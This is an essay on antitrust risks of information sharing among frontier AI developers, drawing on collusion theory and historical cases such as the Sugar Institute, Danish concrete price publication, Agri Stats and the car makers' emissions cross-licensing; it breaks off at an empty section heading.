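# AI Safety Forums, Information Sharing and the Risk of Collusion

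## How shared information can help rivals coordinate

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also cooperate on safety. Several exchange information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, some have signed joint commitments, and since September 2026 they have publicly discussed slowing development together. Rivals in other industries have long met and pooled data, usually through trade associations, and in some of those industries this helped firms fix prices or hold back better products. Whether cooperation on AI safety carries the same danger depends largely on what information the companies share and how they could use it.

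Economists use "collusion" to mean arrangements in which rivals restrain competition among themselves. Collusion is explicit when the firms reach an agreement by communicating, as in a price-fixing cartel. It is tacit when each firm holds back because it expects the others to do the same, and to retaliate if it competes harder. This can happen without any contact between them. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that tacit collusion may not be "collusion" in the legal sense, and is called that because its outcome can look much like a cartel's.

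A facilitating practice is conduct that falls short of a cartel but makes collusion easier to reach, monitor or enforce. The best-known example is information exchange, in which rivals share data directly, through an association or by public announcement. The Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners between the world wars, is a much-studied case.

### Agreeing, detecting, punishing

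Firms that want to collude have to agree on terms, detect violations, and punish them. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the economist George Stigler (1964) assumed that a small group of sellers would like to act as a single monopolist. He argued that they often fail because policing the agreement requires information that is hard to get.

Colluding firms can also find it hard to agree on terms. Stigler observed that a cartel rarely has one price to fix, because buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, and ignoring those differences costs the sellers money. The members therefore need a whole price structure and must decide how detailed to make it. Meeting makes this easier, as do common product definitions and statistics, which leave less to negotiate. Firms that collude tacitly can't settle terms in a meeting, and Ivaldi and colleagues describe the confusion that can follow. If the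 firms have an understanding not to upset one another, they may not know whether it rules out only price cuts or also quality improvements, or whether it rules out a Christmas promotion.

Cartel members also have a reason to cheat, because one that secretly undercuts the agreed price gains more than one that keeps to it. Stigler took it as an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced." If each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers runs a 63% risk of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. A discount to a few large buyers is much safer, so Stigler expected cartels to maintain their prices to small buyers but not to large ones. When no customer reveals the discount, rivals have to infer it from customers switching sellers, but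 customers also switch for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing against somebody who may be using a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds in 50, where chance would predict 15, proves little, but losing 400 in 1,000 is much stronger evidence. Rivals that get more data sooner can therefore confirm cheating sooner.

Firms can punish a cheat simply by returning to normal competition, which lowers everyone's profits. Ivaldi and colleagues also describe harsher punishments, such as temporary price wars that push profits below the normal level. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's vessels. Punishment deters cheating only if the loss outweighs the gain from cheating and the other firms still find it worthwhile to punish after the cheating has happened. Data that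 identify the cheat help meet both conditions, because firms can target the culprit instead of starting a general price war.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models collusion when firms have poor data. Firms can see the market price but not each other's output, and demand rises and falls at random, so a low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or only that demand was weak. The firms settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm restricts its output. When the price drops below it, they all return to the output they would choose under ordinary competition for a fixed period, then resume restricting it. A firm tempted to overproduce weighs the extra profit now against the higher risk of triggering such a period.

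In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this, yet price wars still happen because cheating would pay if firms forgave a low price. Green and Porter concluded that competition policy should recognize that an industry with recurrent price wars may be colluding successfully. The received view was that such wars were failed attempts at collusion. The model also bears on trade associations, although Green and Porter do not make this point themselves. It applies only where firms lack accurate, current figures on one another's market shares. An association that supplied those figures would let firms tell cheating from bad luck, which would remove most of the need for costly price wars.

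### How long can cheating stay hidden?

To illustrate the value of faster detection, suppose two firms each earn 10 a month if they collude and 6 if they compete. A firm that cheats earns 18 a month until its rival discovers the cheating, after which both compete permanently. Let d be the monthly discount factor, meaning the value today of 1 earned a month from now, and let L be the number of months until discovery.

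A firm that keeps to the arrangement earns a stream worth 10/(1 − d). A firm that cheats earns 18 for L months and 6 from then on, which is worth [18(1 − d^L) + 6d^L]/(1 − d). Colluding pays at least as well as cheating if

d^L ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) = 2/3.

The numerator is what a cheat gains each month before discovery, and the denominator is how much its monthly profit falls on discovery.

With d = 0.9, a lag of three months gives 0.729 and collusion survives, while a lag of four months gives 0.656 and it fails. Loyalty is worth 100, compared with 92.5 for cheating for three months and 101.3 for cheating for four. If an association starts to circulate sales figures one month sooner, cutting the lag from four months to three, an arrangement that would have collapsed can last, even though the association has fixed no price and perhaps nobody at its meetings has mentioned one.

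Ivaldi and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for two firms that would earn no profit under competition, in which d^L must be at least 1/2. They also show that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. If punishment follows after one period, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is 1/2 with two firms and 2/3 with three, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking its rivals' shares.

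The example is sensitive to d, and 0.9 is low. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% a month, which no large company pays. At d = 0.99, collusion would survive a lag of 40 months, so a month's delay in the statistics would hardly matter. But d can also reflect the chance that a new entrant or a new product will end the arrangement. In that case, 0.9 means roughly a one-in-ten chance of it ending each month, and the speed of information makes the most difference in such an unsettled market.

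### Which data help

Information is competitively sensitive if it would reduce a rival's uncertainty about how a firm will behave in the market. In its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, the European Commission puts prices first among its examples, followed by costs, capacity, output, customers and plans to enter or leave a market.

The risk of sharing data depends partly on the period it covers. Figures about the future, such as next quarter's price or a planned cut in output, help rivals to agree because each can see what the others intend and adjust. Figures about the recent past help them check whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Old figures help little with either, though how old they must be varies by industry. The Commission has in past cases treated company data more than a year old as historical, but it prefers to compare the age of the data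 with the length of the industry's contracts. For example, three-month-old prices are still current in an industry with year-long contracts, but not in one where prices change weekly.

The level of detail also matters, because company-level figures let colluding firms identify which of them has deviated, while an industry average usually hides this. An average hides less when there are fewer firms. If there are only two, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The Commission says that in a very tight and stable oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers), firms may only need to know that "someone" has deviated, because the rest can then retaliate across the whole market.

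Making information public does not always stop it from helping rivals coordinate. Public data can help customers shop around, and information that a firm has made readily accessible for a legitimate reason is usually not sensitive. But Stigler considered the government's practice of opening sealed bids in public and naming each bidder ideal for catching price-cutters. A firm can also use a public announcement to send a message to rivals. If a firm announces a plan to raise prices or cut capacity in the hope that competitors will follow, the Commission's guidelines treat the announcement much like sharing the plan privately, unless the firm can show that customers benefit from knowing it.

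A recent American case shows the harmful features together. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited the figures, and sold them back in reports that often named each company and ranked it against the others. Grocers and restaurants could not buy the reports, some of which came out weekly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), processors used the reports to find products they could charge more for. The plaintiffs' economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats flagged as low as to cut one that it flagged as high. Under competition, the two should be about equally likely. After pork and turkey processors stopped taking part, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri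 Stats began to report on bacon and fell by 8.6% when it stopped.

These are the plaintiffs' estimates in a case that the parties agreed to settle in May 2026, and "up to" marks the top of a range. The direction is the same for all three products, but the bacon figures do not mirror each other, which suggests either that other causes were at work or that firms keep some of what they have learned. The settlement terms follow the theory fairly closely. They ban sales reports and data less than 45 days old on average, and they open most of the remaining reports to any buyer.

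The Department also describes a harm that requires no collusion. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it knows rivals will see the cut at once and match it. Similarly, if rivals can copy a better method as soon as it shows up in the data, less efficient firms catch up, which is a gain, but developing the next improvement becomes less profitable.

### What sharing is good for

Most information exchanges between rivals differ from Agri Stats. Firms use pooled data to compare their costs with the industry's, hold less stock and plan deliveries of perishable goods. Banks that share credit records can judge a new customer's risk, which makes it easier for new banks to enter the market.

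AI developers also have safety reasons to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that they could learn of incidents before repeating them, adopt test methods that catch what their own staff overlook, and duplicate less research. None of this obviously requires them to disclose prices or launch dates. The European Commission considers non-confidential technical information, such as that on health and safety, generally not commercially sensitive, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that American agencies have taken a similar view of technical data about cyber threats.

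One of the safety arguments, however, is uncomfortably close to cartel theory. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for a developer to verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage." The worry is that each company would like to be careful but fears losing ground if the others are not. A promise to be careful then has the same weakness as a promise to keep prices up, because whoever breaks it secretly does best. The remedy is also the same, which is reliable and prompt information about what rivals are doing. Because the formula for the detection lag applies to both promises, it cannot be used to distinguish a good one from a bad one. That distinction depends on what the firms promise and which facts they need to check it.

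### The legal tests

In the United States the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A violation requires an agreement, and courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as unlawful in itself. Felstead traces the courts' position on tacit coordination to the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Louis Kaplow's *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* criticises the common view that the law should reach only price rises produced by certain kinds of communication, and considers prohibiting every coordinated price rise that authorities can detect and sanction effectively.

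Courts apply one of two main tests to an agreement between rivals. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal whatever the motive and without proof of their effects. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court weighs the agreement's actual harms and benefits to competition. An agreement to exchange information normally falls under the rule of reason. More often than not, though, plaintiffs use an exchange as evidence of some other agreement, such as price fixing. WilmerHale says in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) that the government rarely challenges the exchange itself.

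The rule of reason also covers ancillary restraints, limits that rivals accept as a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. For example, two developers that test each other's models may have to agree on who sees the results. A restraint that does nothing for the project does not qualify for this treatment.

The words "benefits to competition" are the important part of the rule of reason for safety cooperation. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, wrote that this decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety gains against a loss of competition. If so, developers must be able to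 argue that their cooperation preserves or improves competition, because safety gains alone would not be enough to justify it.

Official guidance is currently limited. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. The agencies are not the only ones who can bring cases, since states and private parties can also sue.

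The European counterpart is Article 101 of the EU treaty, which covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The category of concerted practices covers some conduct that American law does not. If one company describes its pricing plans at a meeting and the others only listen, the authorities may presume that the listeners took the plans into account, unless they publicly distanced themselves or reported the matter. Under Article 101(3), a restrictive agreement is still allowed if it produces efficiency gains, passes a fair share of them to consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

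### What frontier developers compete on

Price is the easiest aspect of competition for AI developers to monitor. They publish their prices for subscriptions and for model use per unit of text, so a rival can see a cut to a listed price the same day. Discounts to large corporate customers are private, so any understanding between rivals about them would be weak by Stigler's reasoning.

Anyone can test a model's capability after release, but it is largely hidden before then. A developer that had promised to hold back could break that promise for the length of a training run before outsiders noticed. In the example's terms, L is long, and an agreement to limit capability would probably not last without some view inside the company.

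Release dates are the clearest example of sensitive information about the future. A company that knows its rival will launch nothing before the spring can take longer over its own release, whether or not it uses the extra time for safety tests. An agreement to delay releases also resembles an agreement to restrict output, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to a contract between developers to pause.

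Ivaldi and colleagues find that innovation makes collusion on price harder, since a firm close to a large advance has less to gain from the existing arrangement and less to fear from retaliation. The American Action Forum describes AI leadership as "in constant flux". Market growth makes collusion easier if the number of firms stays fixed, because future profits matter more. In the example, growth of 5% a month would lengthen the tolerable lag from three months to seven. Growth also attracts entrants, who make collusion harder, but the cost of training a frontier model keeps many out.

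Safety costs developers money, but it is also something they sell, especially to businesses that fear an embarrassing or dangerous failure. Two developers that agree to run a certain test before every release have set a minimum, and either can still win customers by doing more. But if they agree to do no more than that test, or not to reveal which of them does it better, customers lose the benefit of competition. The developers would need much the same information to check that the other was keeping either kind of agreement.

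## The Sugar Institute and Danish concrete: what shared data did to prices

In December 1927 the companies that refined nearly all the imported cane sugar in the United States formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. They had far more capacity than they could use, and their margins had been falling for several years. Many of them announced one price but secretly gave favoured customers a discount. In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the refiners sold at least 30% of their sugar with secret concessions in 1927, although five of the fifteen never gave any.

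The refiners discussed a "Code of Ethics" with the Justice Department and adopted it in January 1928. It called on them to end all discrimination between customers and to sell only at prices and terms they had announced publicly. Refiners had long sold most of their sugar in "moves", in which one of them publicly announced that it would raise its price at a fixed time. Buyers then stocked up for a month or so at the old price, and the rise went ahead only if every other refiner followed. The Institute relayed these announcements and required members to keep to them, though a member could still change its price at any time if it announced the change first.

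Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute wrote and enforced rules of trade that made price cuts easier to see. It never fixed prices or set quotas or market shares. It needed many rules because almost any term in a sugar contract could hide a discount. For example, a refiner could ship good sugar and invoice it as water-damaged, so the Institute circulated the amount, location, reason and price of every sale of damaged sugar. It also limited the time buyers had to pay and take delivery, and stopped members from dealing with brokers who also ran warehouses.

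Some of these rules cost the refiners money. Large buyers in Buffalo wanted their sugar shipped by barge. The Institute refused, even when the buyers offered to pay the much higher railroad rate, because barge shipments gave refiners a chance to hide discounts. A group that wanted only to stop unfair treatment of customers would have had little reason to refuse.

Refiners' average margin over the cost of raw sugar and other variable costs rose from about 17 cents per hundred pounds in 1925–27 to 41 cents in 1928–30, in constant dollars. The true increase was probably larger, because these figures use list prices and so leave out the earlier secret discounts. Buyers responded by turning to foreign refiners, whose share of American consumption grew from 2.5% in 1927 to 14.7% in 1933.

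The refiners told the Court that 1927 had been an abnormal year and that their net earnings hardly changed between 1925–26 and 1929–30. But the margin more than doubled between those same years, so the choice of years does not explain the rise. The timing of the increase fits the theory better than what happened later. Margins stayed at about 41 cents from 1936 to 1940, after the Court had struck down most of the Institute's rules. The limits Congress placed on sugar imports in 1934 may have kept margins high, or the refiners may no longer have needed the rules.

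### Inside the meetings

Louis Placé, a vice president of the Philadelphia refiner McCahan, attended the Institute's weekly meetings and wrote more than 500 pages of notes on them between January 1929 and mid-1930. He wrote the notes for about six colleagues and claimed at the trial that he regularly destroyed them. The notes survived and are an unusually candid account of how an association polices its members.

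Members of the Sugar Institute cheated on its rules. Spreckels overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. Arbuckle Brothers knowingly sold to a dummy company fronting for Edgar, a Detroit brokerage that broke the rule against combining brokerage with storage. Texas City accepted a contract giving a buyer 42 days instead of 30 to take delivery, and its owner offered to fire his top three executives over it.

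In Green and Porter's model, described in the previous section, all the firms go back to competing whenever the price falls too low. The refiners' usual response was much milder. A firm caught in a single violation confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If a firm broke a rule openly or repeatedly, the others broke the same rule in response. When one refiner cut its charge for rail freight to the cheaper barge rate, its rivals soon did the same. A member threatened something like a general price war only in the South, where refiners were breaking several rules at once. The California refiner C&H said it would ask the Institute to suspend the whole code in Texas.

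The meetings helped keep retaliation mild by letting refiners find out whether a rival had really cheated. In March 1929 American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of loading barges without charge, which amounted to a secret price cut. Federal replied that its prices were "free on board" and that the phrase meant exactly that. On another occasion an Institute investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show Godchaux selling to Edgar. Placé looked at it after the meeting and decided that it merely reflected Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the other refiners later received notice of the error. Without a meeting, either dispute could have set off a round of price cuts.

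Members also warned one another before they changed their terms. When Savannah had to respond to new competition, it explained its plans at a board meeting before telling the public. Godchaux's representative praised this and complained that refiners who skipped the step had provoked expensive retaliation. The Institute also circulated weekly figures on how much sugar each refiner had sold but not yet delivered. A large backlog suggested that a firm would let its customers overrun the 30-day limit, so its rivals could relax their own deadlines almost at once. The figures cut the detection lag in the previous section's formula to nearly zero for this kind of cheating.

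But cooperation had limits. In 1929, American twice proposed that the Institute control each refiner's output or market share. Nothing came of either proposal, partly because the Institute's lawyer would not allow a discussion that could produce results. In theory, market shares play a large role in detecting cheating, but the refiners made little use of them because they learned more from invoices and investigators.

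Placé's notes are much better evidence of how the Institute worked than of how far it raised prices, which one executive's notes can't establish. He was informing his own colleagues and had no reason to mislead them. The notes suggest that the Institute was most useful as a regular place for refiners to explain themselves, accuse each other and answer accusations. The statistics mattered partly because the refiners could discuss them.

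### What the courts condemned and what they allowed

The U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled on similar exchanges in the timber trade in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). The defendants made about a third of the country's hardwood. They reported their production, stocks and individual sales, including prices and buyers' names, to a central office, which sent back digests. They also met often, and the association's secretary urged them to produce less and charge more. The Court found that the plan was meant to cut output and raise prices, and that it had done so, and held it illegal.

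Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States* (1925). The 22 flooring makers had about 70% of the market, twice the share of the hardwood producers. Their association circulated average costs, stocks and the prices of completed sales, but not current price quotations or buyers' names. It also gave the statistics to the Commerce Department and to trade journals that reached at least 90% of the members' customers.

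The association even supplied a booklet of freight rates, which a member could have added to the average cost figures and a standard profit to arrive at the same delivered price as everyone else. The Court recognised this possibility but found no evidence that members had done so, and their prices were usually lower than those of non-members. It held that collecting and publishing such information was lawful as long as members did not act together on prices or output.

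The flooring makers' conduct was worse than their court victory suggests. Earlier versions of the association had allotted shares of the trade and adopted a plan for minimum prices. The government sued in March 1923, and the association didn't stop attaching each mill's identifying number to its sales until that July. Members stopped discussing prices at meetings after the Court ruled against linseed oil producers in June, though several witnesses admitted that the subject still came up outside meetings. Chief Justice Taft and Justice Sanford dissented. Rivals could reasonably have concluded from the case that careful formatting and good legal advice would protect them.

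The sugar refiners relied heavily on *Maple Flooring* in 1936, and they lost on most points. The U.S. Supreme Court did not object to refiners announcing prices in advance, but it did object to "the steps taken to secure adherence, without deviation", which prevented a refiner from offering a customer a better deal even when circumstances justified one. It also objected to how the Institute shared its statistics. Members could see each refiner's production and deliveries, and deliveries state by state, while buyers got only national totals.

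Even so, the Court did not dissolve the Institute. It removed three paragraphs from the lower court's order that would have stopped refiners from reporting current or future prices through the Institute or giving notice of changes. Refiners could also keep exchanging statistics if buyers had full and fair access to them, and they did not have to publish every confidential detail the Institute learned.

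Economists today would probably worry more about the price announcements, which let a refiner test a price rise on its rivals at little cost. The government told the Court that 38 of the 48 moves attempted under the Institute ended in higher prices. In *United States v. California and Hawaiian Sugar Co* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a consent decree that barred three refiners, including former Institute member C&H, from agreeing to announce price changes in advance.

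The Court looked mainly for evidence that the firms had acted together, such as a secretary's letters about cutting output. The age of the data, its level of detail and buyers' access to it also influenced these rulings, but none of these factors decided a case alone. American agencies later built some of them into official safety zones for data exchange, which they have since withdrawn.

### Why detected cartels are a poor sample

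Famous cases don't show how often trade associations lead to collusion. In 1921 the United States had about 150 associations that circulated their members' prices, and only a few of them ever reached the Supreme Court. Larger samples of cartels have a related problem. Levenstein and Suslow, for example, examined how members communicated in a sample of contemporary international cartels. Such a sample can show what cartels used their meetings for, but it leaves out associations whose members never colluded.

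The share of detected cartels that met through a trade association is a poor guide to the risk of joining an association. Suppose investigators have caught 100 cartels, 40 of which met through a trade association. If the country has 4,000 associations and each of the 40 cartels used a different one, then 40% of detected cartels used an association, but only 1% of associations are known to have hosted a cartel.

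The sample can also be biased in two opposite directions. Associations employ staff and keep minutes, so a cartel that relies on one may be easier to catch than three executives who meet for dinner, which would make associations look more important to cartels than they are. But firms that use an association's figures to coordinate tacitly may break no American law, so they would not appear in the sample.

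### Denmark publishes its concrete prices

The Danish competition authority unintentionally avoided one of these problems when it decided in October 1993 to publish the prices individual plants charged for ready-mixed concrete. The firms had not agreed to exchange anything. They had rigid public list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts, averaging between 25% and 31% on the two grades the authority chose. The authority expected builders to use the published figures to find the cheapest supplier, which it hoped would push prices down.

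Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied what happened next. The authority took prices from invoices at 18 plants in three regions. For each plant it published the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Prices for the two grades rose 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

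The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, where four plants in the sample served most of the market. The authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994. Between April and July, prices at these plants rose by 20–25% and then more or less levelled off. Before publication, the plants' prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by late 1995 the largest discounts had disappeared and prices varied by only 2–4%.

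Concrete is well suited to tacit collusion. A lorry can carry it for only about two hours after mixing, so a customer usually has fewer than five plants to choose from. New firms rarely enter the market, and one plant's concrete is much the same as another's. Secret discounts were the main way to compete, and publishing prices exposed them.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994, but output was still below its 1991 level. In 1987 the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity, so a capacity shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices were flat, and cement, the most important ingredient, became cheaper. These conditions don't explain why two neighbouring plants in Aarhus raised their prices together by a quarter.

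The study has important gaps. The authority refused to release its earlier prices, and the economists had no figures from regions where it published nothing, so they could not compare prices with and without disclosure. The national estimate also depends heavily on the Aarhus region, which made up about 70% of the index. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen and in Northern Jutland, which fits the explanation, because the Copenhagen sample covered only half of the region's plants and those in Northern Jutland were so far apart that they may hardly have competed in the first place.

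The average price of all Danish concrete did not rise in step with the prices of the two published grades. Perhaps the effect was mainly local, or firms kept giving discounts on grades that the authority was not watching, so builders' total bills may have risen by less than the headline figure suggests. The authority concluded that actual prices had moved towards list prices only by rising, and it officially ended publication in December 1996.

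Price disclosure need not always have this result. It should help buyers most when they know little about sellers' prices and can easily switch once they learn more. A Danish builder with four possible suppliers could ask each for a quote, so builders probably learned less from the published prices than the plants learned about one another. There is some similar evidence from the United States, where Congress required railroads to disclose the terms of individual contracts. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies that concluded freight rates rose as a result.

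The concrete makers' own trade association could not easily have provided the same price data. A firm that gives secret discounts has reason to hide them from its association too, and the association would have needed costly checks to catch it. The competition authority collected real invoices, so the firms could believe its figures. AI developers that let outside evaluators check their safety claims would gain the same kind of credibility.

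### Agri Stats after the settlement

Agri Stats also offered verified data, which it took directly from meat processors' accounting systems. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, and a federal judge in Minnesota refused to end the case before trial (Koenig, 2026, *Agri Stats To Face DOJ In May Info-Sharing Antitrust Trial*). Agri Stats settled with the Department and six states on 7 May 2026, the month the trial was due. It has also settled other suits over chicken, pork and turkey, according to Neeley (2026) in *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*.

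The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists settlement terms beyond the limits on sales reports and recent data described earlier. Agri Stats must stop reporting production, cost and labour figures for individual companies or plants, and a court-approved monitor will check compliance. Its subsidiary EMI may keep publishing price reports, which are less detailed and available to anyone interested. The terms become a final judgment only if the court finds, after 60 days of public comment, that they serve the public interest.

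The government's case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the reports were illegal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Agri Stats denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and that its president credited the company with making the chicken industry more efficient. One critic quoted in Raw Story's *'It's a gut punch'* argued that the settlement "legalizes meat price-fixing" and merely lets giant retailers and distributors join in.

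The Danish experience lends that criticism some support, since concrete prices rose even though every builder in Denmark could read them. The figures were also about three months old, older than the 45-day average that the settlement requires. Opening the reports to buyers and delaying them may therefore achieve less than the Department hopes. But the Danish authority published each plant's actual prices, and the settlement bans both non-public prices and figures for individual companies. If the Danish case is a good guide, those two bans will do more to prevent price increases than public access or delay.

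## Car makers and emission controls: joint technical work that held technology back

Car makers compete on what their cars can do as well as on price, whereas sugar refiners and concrete makers had little but price to compete on. Competition authorities have three times accused car makers of agreeing not to compete on how clean or recyclable their cars were. These cases are close precedents for AI safety because the technology at issue mostly protected people other than the buyer. The two emissions cases also grew out of joint engineering work with a respectable purpose.

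### Smog and the shared patents

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, mixed gasoline vapour, ozone and oxides of nitrogen in a test chamber, exposed them to ultraviolet light and produced smog. Car makers had denied that their products contributed to the smog over Los Angeles. They now acknowledged it and handed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), whose members built about 99% of American cars, trucks and buses.

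Car makers had little commercial reason to develop emission controls quickly. A buyer would pay for a pollution device but share the cleaner air with everyone else in the city. When a Los Angeles County official went to Detroit to ask about exhaust controls, an executive asked whether such devices would sell more cars. The head of General Motors' fuels department wrote that nobody could justify developing them "on a business basis" unless the law required them.

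These remarks come from a memo in which Justice Department staff recommended criminal charges against the AMA and the four largest car makers. The Department did not follow the recommendation, and the public saw the memo only when Congressman Phillip Burton placed a leaked copy in the Congressional Record (1971). The staff drew on company papers and grand jury testimony, but they were building a case and chose the extracts themselves. Defence lawyers had no chance to challenge the memo at trial.

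The car makers signed a cross-licensing agreement in July 1955. Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents for free, and they pooled technical data through an AMA committee. If one company bought an outsider's patent for more than $300, the others could use it if they shared the cost. If one company agreed to pay an outsider a royalty, the others could pay the same rate. A juror suggested to William Scherer, the AMA's patent manager, that an inventor who accepted 10 cents a device from one company could get no more from the next. Scherer agreed that the rate became a ceiling, but pointed out that the inventor would sell many more devices.

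Like the Agri Stats reports, the shared patents could spread a good method quickly, but they left each company with less to gain from developing the next one. According to the minutes of a 1955 meeting, Chrysler engineer Charles Heinen had repeatedly argued that "no one company should be in a position to capitalize upon" a solution to smog.

### The alleged agreement on dates

The Justice Department staff alleged that, beyond sharing patents, the companies had reached understandings not to use pollution controls to compete in publicity, to announce any new device together, and to install it only on an agreed date. In January 1958 the AMA's engineering committee voted to reaffirm "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date". Scherer told the grand jury that the companies had such an understanding.

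The clearest example involves the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, from which roughly a quarter of a car's pollution escaped. In 1959 General Motors found that a simple valve long used on military vehicles could stop most of it. The 1955 agreement did not cover crankcases, so General Motors could have fitted the valve on its own and advertised it. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to crankcases and fitted the valve together, on 1961 models sold in California.

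Engineers at General Motors and Ford thought they could fit the valve nationwide for 1962, and two smaller companies told an AMA group that they were willing to do so, but none of the four did. When federal officials asked for the valve on all cars, the AMA invited members to send reasons against it, and a General Motors engineer remarked that the AMA was looking for "problems that will justify a negative decision". The AMA's directors eventually settled on fitting the valve to 1963 models, after Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation.

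Chrysler strained the arrangement further. By the early 1960s its engineers could cut exhaust emissions with a valve and some adjustments to the carburettor and ignition. Heinen told a Du Pont researcher in 1961 that the rest of the industry would chastise Chrysler severely if it sought California's approval alone. Chrysler still supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars with the system in 1964, and the county decided to buy only Chryslers where it could. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". In 1965 Ford offered cars with exhaust controls to the county.

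In March 1964 the Automobile Manufacturers Association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. But California law would require controls about a year after the state had approved any two devices, whoever made them. That June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and by August the car makers had promised their own systems for their 1966 models.

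Scherer's testimony and the committee votes are good evidence that the companies coordinated their dates, but weaker evidence of how much delay this caused. By the staff's own account, the attempt to put off exhaust controls until 1967 failed, as did an attempt to hold back an improved crankcase system until 1965. The original valve reached most of the country perhaps one model year late. The staff also investigated whether the companies had boycotted outside inventors and decided the evidence was too weak, which makes the rest of the memo somewhat more believable.

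The companies might have moved slowly even without an agreement, since few buyers would pay for clean exhaust. But Los Angeles County rewarded Chrysler for moving first, and the other companies resented this, which suggests they expected some competition over pollution.

### A settlement instead of a trial

The grand jury sat for 18 months but issued no indictment. In January 1969 the Justice Department filed a civil suit instead. It accused the AMA, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents for them. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. According to Time's *Autos*, the federal government had encouraged that work.

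The two sides then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. States and cities with their own claims wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, but the companies refused, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The court approved the settlement in October 1969 without hearing any testimony, so the case produced no finding that the companies had conspired.

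The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reworded the decree in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The new version barred the companies from conspiring to limit the development, manufacture or sale of pollution controls. They could not agree to delay installation, to restrict one another's choice of installation date, or to refrain from filing individual statements with regulators. They also had to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement to anyone who asked, generally without royalties. Joint research remained lawful, and in 1984 Congress gave research joint ventures some statutory protection.

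The original decree was stricter than the 1982 version. It prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The 1982 version allowed them to file joint statements but required them to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements with other manufacturers, including those that restricted publicity about research.

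States, cities and other plaintiffs continued with more than 30 suits of their own, seeking to make the companies fit controls, at company expense, to cars already on the road. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, federal judge Real (1973) held that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installation, but dismissed the claims because antitrust law protects competition and cannot be used to clean up a nuisance. The plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in development, and had told him that the companies were by then "competing like crazy".

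### Small tanks for AdBlue

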